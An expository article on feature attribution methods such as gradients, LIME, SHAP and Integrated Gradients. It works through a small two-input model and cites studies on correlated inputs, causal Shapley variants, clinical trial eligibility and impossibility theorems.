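# Feature importance methods and the limits of identifying which inputs and steps shaped a model's output

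## What an importance score is and how it is computed

Feature importance methods give each input of a machine learning model a number for how much it shaped the model's output. The inputs are called features, such as columns in a table, pixels in an image or words in a text. The number is called an importance score, or attribution. Researchers developed the best-known methods for classifiers of images, texts and tables. The same arithmetic can also be applied to units that are not inputs, such as a neuron inside a network or a sentence in a chain of reasoning.

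People want importance scores because a trained model gives an output without reasons. It may pass thousands of inputs through millions of internal parameters that no person chose. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list credit scoring and medical diagnosis among the areas that now use machine learning, and note that models inform or automate high-stakes decisions in many settings. They also point out that several models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. A good test result therefore doesn't show which features a model relies on.

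*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example of a classifier that tested well while relying on irrelevant words. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Importance scores for a single post put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

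### One output, a whole dataset, and the world outside

An importance score can be local, concerning one output such as the risk figure for one loan applicant, or global, concerning the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into a single framework. It describes a common global measure, which is how much worse the model predicts across all the data when a feature is missing.

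A small model shows how far apart local and global scores can lie, and it will serve for every method below. It has two inputs, a and b, and computes

f = 2a + 3b + 4ab.

When b is 0, switching a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2. When b is 1, the same switch raises it by 6. If b is 1 in half of the data, the average effect of a is 4, which is not its effect in any individual case. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that a feature that is important overall may not be important in a particular case, and vice versa.

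Local and global scores both describe the model, but readers can easily mistake them for descriptions of the world. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it could rely on the ID, and a high score for the ID would then be correct. Giving the patient a new number would change the prediction but not the illness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that an attribution can be interpreted as a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions.

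### Slopes and single removals

At a = b = 1, the model's output is 9. Of this, 2 comes from a alone, 3 comes from b alone, and 4 appears only when both are present. Dividing up the 9 requires a baseline, a reference input whose output is compared with the model's output. Here the baseline is a = b = 0, where the output is 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base the need for a baseline on how people assign blame, which always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest an all-black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text.

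The cheapest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the actual input.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient as an importance score for image classifiers by analogy with a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes all the slopes. For the small model the slopes are 2 + 4b and 3 + 4a, so at a = b = 1 the scores are (6, 7).

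Removing one feature at a time gives a score by subtraction:

score of feature i = f(all features) − f(all features except i).

Without a the output falls from 9 to 3, and without b it falls from 9 to 2, so the scores are again (6, 7). Slope and removal agree here only because the model is linear in a for fixed b and linear in b for fixed a. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they disagree, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is 0, but setting x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Real networks have many such flat stretches, where the gradient is 0 even for the feature that brought the output to that level.

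One can also run the subtraction from the other end, starting with nothing and adding a single feature. That gives (2, 3).

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing an input usually means replacing its value with something else, such as zero, an average, or values drawn from other cases. When inputs are correlated, the choice of replacement can change the scores considerably.

### LIME's local fit

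LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the newsgroup classifier. It treats the model as a black box and fits a simple one to its behaviour near a single input. The procedure first turns the input into a list of parts that are either present or absent, such as words in a post or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then deletes random selections of parts, runs the model on each damaged version, and fits a weighted linear model g to the results by minimising

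Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is a damaged version of the input x, D is a distance, and the weight π makes versions close to the original count more. The term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts that can receive a score, because people can't easily take in a list of a thousand scores. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

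The small model's input has only four versions, with outputs 0, 2, 3 and 9. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit has coefficients (4, 5) and a constant of −1, so it predicts 8 at a = b = 1, where the model gives 9. If each version with one feature missing has a third of the original's weight, and the version with both missing has a ninth, the coefficients become (5, 6). They approach (6, 7) as σ, the width of the neighbourhood, shrinks further. The user sets this width, and changing it changes the coefficients even though the model stays the same.

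Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot express the reason, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit. They proposed measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled versions and showing users the result along with the scores.

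### The Shapley value and SHAP

Game theory has a problem with the same structure, which is how to divide a sum that several players earn together when what each one adds depends on who else is there. In the solution Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, players arrive one at a time, and each player's share is the amount their arrival adds to the total, averaged over all possible orders.

With features as players, v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the group S are present. For the small model, v is 0 with neither feature, 2 with a, 3 with b and 9 with both. If a arrives first it adds 2, and b then adds 7. If b arrives first it adds 3, and a then adds 6. The averages are (4, 5). For p features the general formula is

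φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!,

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The weight w(S) is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The method owes its standing to a theorem. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of these conditions (axioms):

- **Completeness**, which game theorists call efficiency: the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
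- **Symmetry**: two features that add the same amount to every group receive the same score.
- **Dummy**: a feature that adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- **Additivity**: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

The example shows how the proof works. By additivity, the three terms of f can be scored separately and the scores added. In the model 2a, the feature b is a dummy and gets 0, so by completeness a gets 2. Likewise, b gets 3 in the model 3b. In the model 4ab the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 2. In total, a gets 2 + 2 = 4 and b gets 3 + 2 = 5. Sarpong and Commey give the general proof, which breaks any v into terms that are nonzero only when every member of a certain group is present, and splits each term equally among that group's members.

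SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) methods brought this approach into everyday use. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S, so the baseline is an average over data rather than a single point. If a and b are each 1 in half of the data, independently of one another, the average output is 3.5, and the SHAP scores at a = b = 1 are (2.5, 3). These sum to 5.5, the difference between the average output of 3.5 and the output of 9 at this input. With the single baseline of zero, the scores are (4, 5), as before.

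Lundberg and Lee also showed how LIME relates to the Shapley value. Both express an output as a constant plus one number for each feature present, a form they found in six existing methods. Within that form they proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once. The scores must sum correctly, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change in the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same in every combination. LIME's customary weights break at least one of these. Another set of weights repairs it, namely

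π(z) = (p − 1) / [C(p, k) · k · (p − k)],

where k is the number of features present and C(p, k) the number of ways to choose k out of p. For k = 0 and k = p the weight is infinite, which forces the fit through both the baseline output and the actual output. In the example this means that the two scores must sum to 9 while staying as close as possible to the single-feature outputs 2 and 3. The solution adds 2 to each and arrives at (4, 5). The resulting method carries the name Kernel SHAP.

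The uniqueness theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't settle which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several definitions of v in use and found that they give very different results. Some assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model never reads. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one version. That judgment is harsh, but someone who reports only having "computed Shapley values" does leave out the choice of v, which determines the scores.

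### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient and repaired its blindness on flat stretches. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, both inputs equal α along the line, so the slope for a is 2 + 4α and the slope for b is 3 + 4α. Their integrals from 0 to 1 are 4 and 5. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change between its ends.

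That holds for any path, but different paths give different scores. Raising a first and then b gives (2, 7), while raising b first gives (6, 3). The Shapley value with a single baseline averages the scores over all such one-at-a-time paths, while Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal path. The two methods give the same scores for this model, but Sundararajan and colleagues describe one where they differ. The model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the actual input at (1, 3). Along the diagonal, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire credit of 1. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because neither raises the output until the other has been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

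The argument for the diagonal is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. These results don't determine which baseline to use. Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from (4, 5) to (0, 7). The scores now divide the output's increase from 2 to 9, and a gets 0 because its value is the same at the baseline and the input.

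### Where the joint term goes

Every disagreement in the example, for the baseline of zero, concerns the 4 that appears only when both features are present.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Share of the joint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each feature alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | none to either |
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients | 4 | 5 | 9 | half to each |
| LIME with weights 1, 1/3, 1/9 | 5 | 6 | 11 | three quarters to each |
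| Removing each feature, gradient | 6 | 7 | 13 | all of it to both |

Each row describes the model correctly, so more data or computing power would not show which one is right. Someone who wants to know what happens if a disappears should use the 6. Someone who has to divide exactly 9 points of credit needs (4, 5) or another split that adds up to 9. The differences are harder to trace in larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

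Scores that satisfy completeness can mislead because they add up to the full change in output without showing how inputs interact. At a = b = 1, the models 4a + 5b and 2a + 3b + 4ab have the same Shapley scores, (4, 5), although only the second has a joint term. Setting a to 0 reduces the first model's output to 5 and the second's to 3. Separate methods for measuring interactions exist because the scores alone don't reveal this difference.

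Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness and additivity and gives irrelevant features a zero, each score for a smooth model equals the model's gradient in that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a correction. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the correction. In the example, the gradient part is (6, 7) and the correction is (−2, −2), and the joint term is the only source of curvature. A method that obeys these axioms may therefore inherit the known faults of gradients when the model is nearly linear. Their alternative keeps additivity and gives up completeness. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output with that feature held at its actual value, which gives 5.5 and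 6 in the example if a and b range evenly between 0 and 1. The sum of these two scores has no particular meaning, which is a drawback only if the scores are meant to divide credit between the features.

### The cost of many features

Two features form four groups, counting the empty one, and p features form 2ᵖ. That is about a million groups for 20 features and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Covert and colleagues note that without simplifying assumptions, the Shapley value and LIME's fit both require the model's output for every group, whereas removing features one at a time takes only one extra run per feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at around 20 features.

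Beyond that, people estimate the scores by sampling. One method draws random orders of the features and averages the change in output when each feature is added. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, because each pixel is a feature and they are added one at a time. Kernel SHAP instead fits its regression to a sample of the groups. Integrated Gradients doesn't use groups and, by Sundararajan and colleagues' estimate, needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

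Other shortcuts use the structure of the model. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in a number of steps proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For a hundred trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, T·L·D² is about 230,000.

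Some results in complexity theory suggest limits on such shortcuts. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that with independent features, computing SHAP is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, which can be intractable even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Averaging over the actual dataset instead makes the problem #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting problems with no known fast solution. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) adds that the difficulty depends jointly on the version of SHAP, the type of model and the assumed distribution of the data. For example, TreeSHAP is fast on decision trees under its own rules for absent features, but earlier work cited in that paper found the computation NP-hard for decision trees when the data follow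 a fairly simple model of dependence.

Grouping features, such as scoring 50 patches of an image instead of 10,000 pixels, takes much less computation and makes the result easier to read. But each patch gets only one score, which doesn't show how importance varies within it.

### Steps in a sequence as features

The features in these formulas don't have to be inputs. Covert and colleagues observe that removal works on any function that accepts missing parts, including a hidden layer of a network, and Sarpong and Commey mention work that treats single neurons as the players in Shapley's game. Steps in a sequence, such as sentences of reasoning or actions by an AI agent, can also be scored if v(S) is defined as the final result when only the steps in S take place.

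Steps are harder to score than pixels because later steps depend on earlier ones, whereas blacking out one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that a and b in the small model are steps, and that b comes after a and occurs only if a has occurred. Deleting a from the finished record while leaving b in place lowers the result from 9 to 3, an effect of 6. If we instead delete a and let the process run on from there, b never happens and the result falls to 0, an effect of 9. The effect of 6 measures what a contributes directly, given everything that followed, while the effect of 9 also includes what a contributes through b.

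The Shapley average also has a problem here, because half of its orders put b before a, which cannot happen in a real run. Keeping only the possible order gives scores of (2, 7). These satisfy completeness, but they assign the whole joint term to the later step, even though that step would not exist without the earlier one. Language models also usually draw each next word at random from a range of likely ones, so a single rerun without some step may end differently for reasons unrelated to that step. Measuring the step's effect therefore requires resampling, in which the model generates again from the chosen point many times.

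## Loan default and gene expression: two scores for correlated inputs

Columns in a real table usually carry overlapping information. For example, people with a large waist tend to have a high body mass index (BMI). When a SHAP method removes a column, it usually picks the replacement value by one of two rules. Sarpong and Commey note that the rules agree when the features are independent, but generally not when they are correlated.

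Write x_S for the actual values of the features that the method keeps, and X_R for random values of the rest. Interventional removal draws the missing features from their overall distribution in the data and ignores the kept ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the kept features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

For a person with a waist of 120 cm, interventional removal fills in the BMI of a random person in the dataset, who may be thin. Conditional removal fills in the BMI of someone whose waist is also 120 cm. Some papers call the interventional rule "marginal" and the conditional rule "observational". In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried both rules on health, loan and gene data and argued that the right choice depends on the application.

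### A column and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the smallest example. Two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b always equals a. The model is f = a. Its average output is ½, and at a = b = 1 it outputs 1, so the scores for a and b must sum to ½.

Under interventional removal, keeping only a gives an output of 1. Keeping only b gives ½, because the method draws a at random. Adding a therefore raises the output by ½ whether it is added first or second, and adding b never changes the output, so the Shapley scores are (½, 0).

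Under conditional removal, keeping only b also gives 1, because every case with b = 1 has a = 1. Whichever feature is added first contributes ½, and the other contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ¼.

Both answers are correct, but for different questions. The scores (½, 0) suit someone who wants to change the output by editing the model's inputs, since editing b does nothing. Someone who wants to know which columns carry information about the output needs (¼, ¼), since either column alone predicts it exactly.

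Feature b can score ¼ even though f does not use it. Janzing and colleagues explain that the Shapley value guarantees zero to a feature that adds nothing to v, not to every feature that f does not use. Conditional removal produces a v in which b does add something.

### Mortality, loans and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues worked with linear models, where a feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, whether or not the features are correlated. For conditional scores, they assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution. One of their simulated models is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has an average of zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional scores are (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have unit variance and correlation ρ, and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores of x₂ and x₃ are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which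 both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

The same effect appears in real data from a health survey of 25,535 people in the United States. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. Interventional removal gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional removal gave it credit, and including it lowered the other features' relative scores. Conditional scores therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even columns the model has no access to. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model may still depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates after the developer has removed the attribute. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such substitutes.

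Their loan experiment used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, with features such as the applicant's age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. A logistic regression predicted whether each applicant would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value under each rule. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and tracked the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The log odds fell much further under the interventional ranking.

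That result was largely predictable, because in a linear model, setting one feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional score. No other ranking could have done better on this test. The experiment does show that the conditional ranking performs much worse on real data, because following it means changing columns that the model hardly uses. The experiment also assumes that applicants could change every column separately, but they can't change their age.

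For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Nobody can tell from real data alone which genes determine the response to a drug, so they simulated a response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of each type of score. At every cutoff, the top of the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the top of the interventional ranking, and both rankings did better than a random order.

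The scores differ because the Lasso penalty tends to keep a few of several correlated genes and drop the others, and it may drop the gene that matters. Interventional removal then gives that gene a score of zero, while conditional removal gives it a share of the credit. That share doesn't show which gene in the group matters, but it keeps the gene on the list for further testing.

Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features, recovered more of the true genes than Lasso when both used interventional scores. Elastic Net with interventional scores also worked about as well as Lasso with conditional scores. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model can therefore sometimes replace changing the explanation method. All of this evidence comes from linear models and a simulated linear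 response, which is a favourable setting for both methods.

### Inputs that never occur

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional rule is the better one for explaining a model. They distinguish a property of a person from the number that someone enters into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one number, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been. Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(X_S = x_S), and the interventional formula above gives its effect on the output. The missing features stay correlated with one another but not with the features held fixed.

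Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used interventional removal as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was the right quantity and warned against "improving" it. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP use interventional removal by default.

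Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of score on linear models, and the interventional scores came closer to the "true" contribution, which they defined as an input's weight times its distance from the average. This result adds little to the argument, because for a linear model that definition is the interventional score.

The main objection to interventional removal is that it runs the model on input combinations that never occur. In the example of the copied column, it needs the output at a = 1, b = 0. This is harmless if we know that f = a, but a trained model was trained only on data in which a and b are equal. The models a, b and 6a − 5b give the same outputs on such data. Their interventional scores at a = b = 1 are (½, 0), (0, ½) and (3, −2.5), while the conditional scores are (¼, ¼) for all three. The interventional scores depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine.

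A defender can answer that the three models do differ. If a fault in the data pipeline sets b to 0 while a stays at 1, the model 6a − 5b outputs 6, and the conditional scores do not reveal this possibility. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether behaviour outside the data matters. It matters much more to someone testing how a model could fail than to someone who wants to know which measurements are informative.

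Another version draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the problem of impossible inputs worse. The analysts in its study still rated this version the clearest, but that rating is not evidence that its scores are accurate.

The matching objection to conditional removal is that it credits inputs the model doesn't use, and the amounts can be large. Gnasso simulated the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and an unused feature x₂. Each feature's global score measures how much it reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. x₁ contributes 4 to the output's variance, and knowing x₂ alone removes 0.8² = 64% of that, or 2.56. Once x₁ is known, x₂ removes nothing, so the Shapley average for x₂ is 1.28. This is more than the 1.00 for x₃, which the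 model does use. Interventional removal gives x₂ a score of exactly 0 and raises the score of x₁ from 2.72 to 4.

Gnasso thinks the two rules estimate different quantities, so he doesn't treat the 1.28 as a mistake. The conditional quantity is harder to estimate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the need to model conditional expectations as the disadvantage of conditional scores, and in principle there is one to model for every group of features. Gnasso's method adds confidence intervals to these scores. In the simulation with x₂, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time for x₁ and 70% for x₂. More data did not fix this when features were nearly collinear. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88% for a correlated pair, when the method assumed the wrong form of dependence between them.

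### Adding what causes what

Neither rule uses the direction of influence between features, but several variants of the Shapley value do. Causal Shapley values set the kept features by intervening in the world, so that anything they cause changes too, and then average the model's output. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes them from do-Shapley values, which average the real outcome instead. Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

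The copied column shows how much the direction matters. These are the scores for f = a at a = b = 1:

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional removal | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional removal | ¼ | ¼ |
| Causal Shapley, if a causes b | ½ | 0 |
| Causal Shapley, if b causes a | ¼ | ¼ |
| Asymmetric Shapley, if a causes b | ½ | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, if b causes a | 0 | ½ |

In the last row, all the credit goes to a column that the model never reads. This makes sense if the question is where the information in the prediction originally came from, but it is absurd as a description of the model's code.

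van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, had a question of this kind about colorectal cancer. Their data covered 845 patients, and their best model predicted relapse-free survival from gene data, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site. They measured its accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.754, and a model without the gene data reached 0.731. A drop of 0.023 suggests that genes hardly matter, but tumour stage carries much of the same information and compensates when the genes are missing.

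Conditional Shapley values divided the model's 0.254 improvement over guessing differently, with 0.130 for the genes and 0.091 for tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues then assumed that genes influence stage and not the reverse, and allowed only orders in which the genes came first. The genes' share rose to 0.173 and stage's fell to 0.062. The model and data stayed the same, so the rise came entirely from the assumed direction. They warn against interpreting these values causally without further assumptions.

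*RelShap* (2026) requires only knowing that one column determines another, as a postcode might determine a town. In its worked example, the model is a weighted sum of two columns, and the first column determines the second. *RelShap* moves half of the second column's interventional score to the first.

Correlation can also make a harmless feature look protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulated patients who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose was 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 for patients with diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast had no effect on who had diabetes, but large breakfasts received negative scores under conditional removal, as if they lowered the risk. After 25 grams of carbohydrate, the rule predicts about 95 for a healthy patient and 135 for a diabetic one, so a reading of 130 suggests diabetes. After 100 grams, the predictions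 are 125 and 165, so the same reading suggests no diabetes.

Their remedy, cc-Shapley, uses observed values of the feature under study but sets the other features by intervention. Intervening on glucose cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast's score becomes zero. Martin and Haufe report that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative score in this example, while do-Shapley values give every feature, including glucose, a score of zero because none of them causes diabetes.

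The negative score accurately describes a good diagnostic model, which should lower its estimate after a large breakfast. The score is misleading only if read as a statement about the causes of diabetes. The zero from cc-Shapley suits a search for risk factors, but an auditor who saw only the zero could miss that the model uses the breakfast column.

All these variants need causal knowledge, but in different amounts. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) says that asymmetric values use an ordering of the features, causal Shapley values a partial ordering, and do-Shapley values a full causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data with a standard procedure, the PC algorithm. Martin and Haufe point out that observations alone do not in general reveal causal structure. The copied column is an extreme case. Because a and b are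 always equal, the data cannot show which causes the other, yet the scores in the table depend on the direction.

Gnasso recommends a single score for a group of features whose correlation is about 0.9 or more. In the example, a and b together score ½ under every rule in the table, but this score doesn't show which of the two columns the model uses.

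## Clinical trial criteria: what a score of zero shows

Conditional removal can assign importance to a column that the model never uses. The reverse mistake is to take a score of zero as proof that a feature has no effect. This could do harm in cancer research, where eligibility rules determine which patients may join a drug trial. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021), Liu, Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values to look for rules that trials could relax.

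Trial designers often set strict rules to protect participants, but the rules also keep people out. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports from the study that eight in ten patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials, and that almost 90% of trials did not fill their places by the deadline. In The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021), co-author James Zou explains that strict thresholds for laboratory values exclude many women and older patients.

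### Scoring eligibility rules

The team built an open-source program, Trial Pathfinder, which analyses survival in groups of patients defined by different eligibility criteria (Siranosian, 2022, *A conversation with James Zou*). It selects the health records of patients who would have met a chosen set of criteria and estimates the hazard ratio for overall survival. This is the death rate among patients on the trial drug divided by the death rate among comparison patients, so a value below 1 favours the drug. The team used records covering 61,094 patients from 280 clinics in the United States to imitate completed lung cancer trials.

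The features here are the eligibility rules, and v(S) is the hazard ratio among patients who satisfy every rule in S. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that rule to the others. Leaving out a rule lets more patients in, so a missing rule needs no replacement value.

According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, some common eligibility criteria, such as those on laboratory results, barely affected the outcome. Only 30% of the patients who had received the treatment met the original criteria. Relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports the 0.05 change as an increase, but The Stanford Daily also reports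 a decrease.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) dispute how the team interpreted the scores. They quote the study's conclusion that rules with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio", and argue that this inference is unsafe and that the problem extends to every method that satisfies two common axioms.

### A score as evidence in a test

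Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an importance score as someone running a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by at most δ from its actual value, and has two candidate answers. For a loan applicant, these could be that a higher income raises the predicted chance of approval or that it lowers it. The user must choose between them using only the scores, at random if necessary.

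Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first answer when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second answer when that one is true. Both are worst cases, so each takes its value from whichever matching model gives the user the most trouble. A user who ignores the scores and picks the second answer with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These sum to 1, so scores are informative only if they allow a larger sum. The theorem rules this out for any complete and linear method:

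specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Completeness has its usual meaning. Linearity applies to models that are sums of single-feature functions. It requires each feature's score to equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with interventional removal satisfy both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but leave the proof to future work.

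The theorem also rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values in that interval but outside the range under test. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the candidate ways inside the tested range and continue in straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and the usual scores do reveal how a linear model behaves.

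### One score for opposite behaviours

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a feature has the actual value x = 0, the baseline is the single point x = 3, and the tested range runs from −1 to 1. Within this range, model P computes f(x) = x and model Q computes f(x) = −x. Between x = 1 and x = 3, P falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and Q rises in a straight line from −1 to 0. Any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of f(0) − f(3), which is 0 for both models. Yet a small increase in x from its actual value raises the output of P and lowers the output of Q.

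If both lines instead fall to −5 at x = 3, both scores are 5. Changing the slope outside the tested range can therefore produce any score, whatever the model's local behaviour. In a model with more features, linearity lets us add functions of the other features without changing this score. If the baseline is a distribution, changing the outer slope changes the average output, which has the same effect as changing f(3).

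To prove the theorem, suppose the user picks the second answer with probability h when they see the shared score. Specificity is at most 1 − h because P fits the first answer, and sensitivity is at most h because Q fits the second, so sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1.

The theorem shows that for any difference in local behaviour a user wants to detect, some pair of models has exactly that difference and the same scores. This is stronger than the fact that two different models can share a score, which is true of any short summary of a model.

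The gradient does separate P from Q, since their slopes at 0 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough range, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. Complete and linear methods do no better than guessing on the same task, however small the range, because they depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. However, the gradient gives no information about the model's behaviour further away.

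Worst cases may be rare, so the paper also considers averages over simple models. One example is f = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.64, the score is 0.36a − 1. The slope and score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws. The paper's general proposition puts the error rate above 25%, but the printed proof leaves out the baseline's average, and the bound fails for some baselines the proposition allows. With a single baseline at 0.8, for example, the signs disagree in only about 2% of draws.

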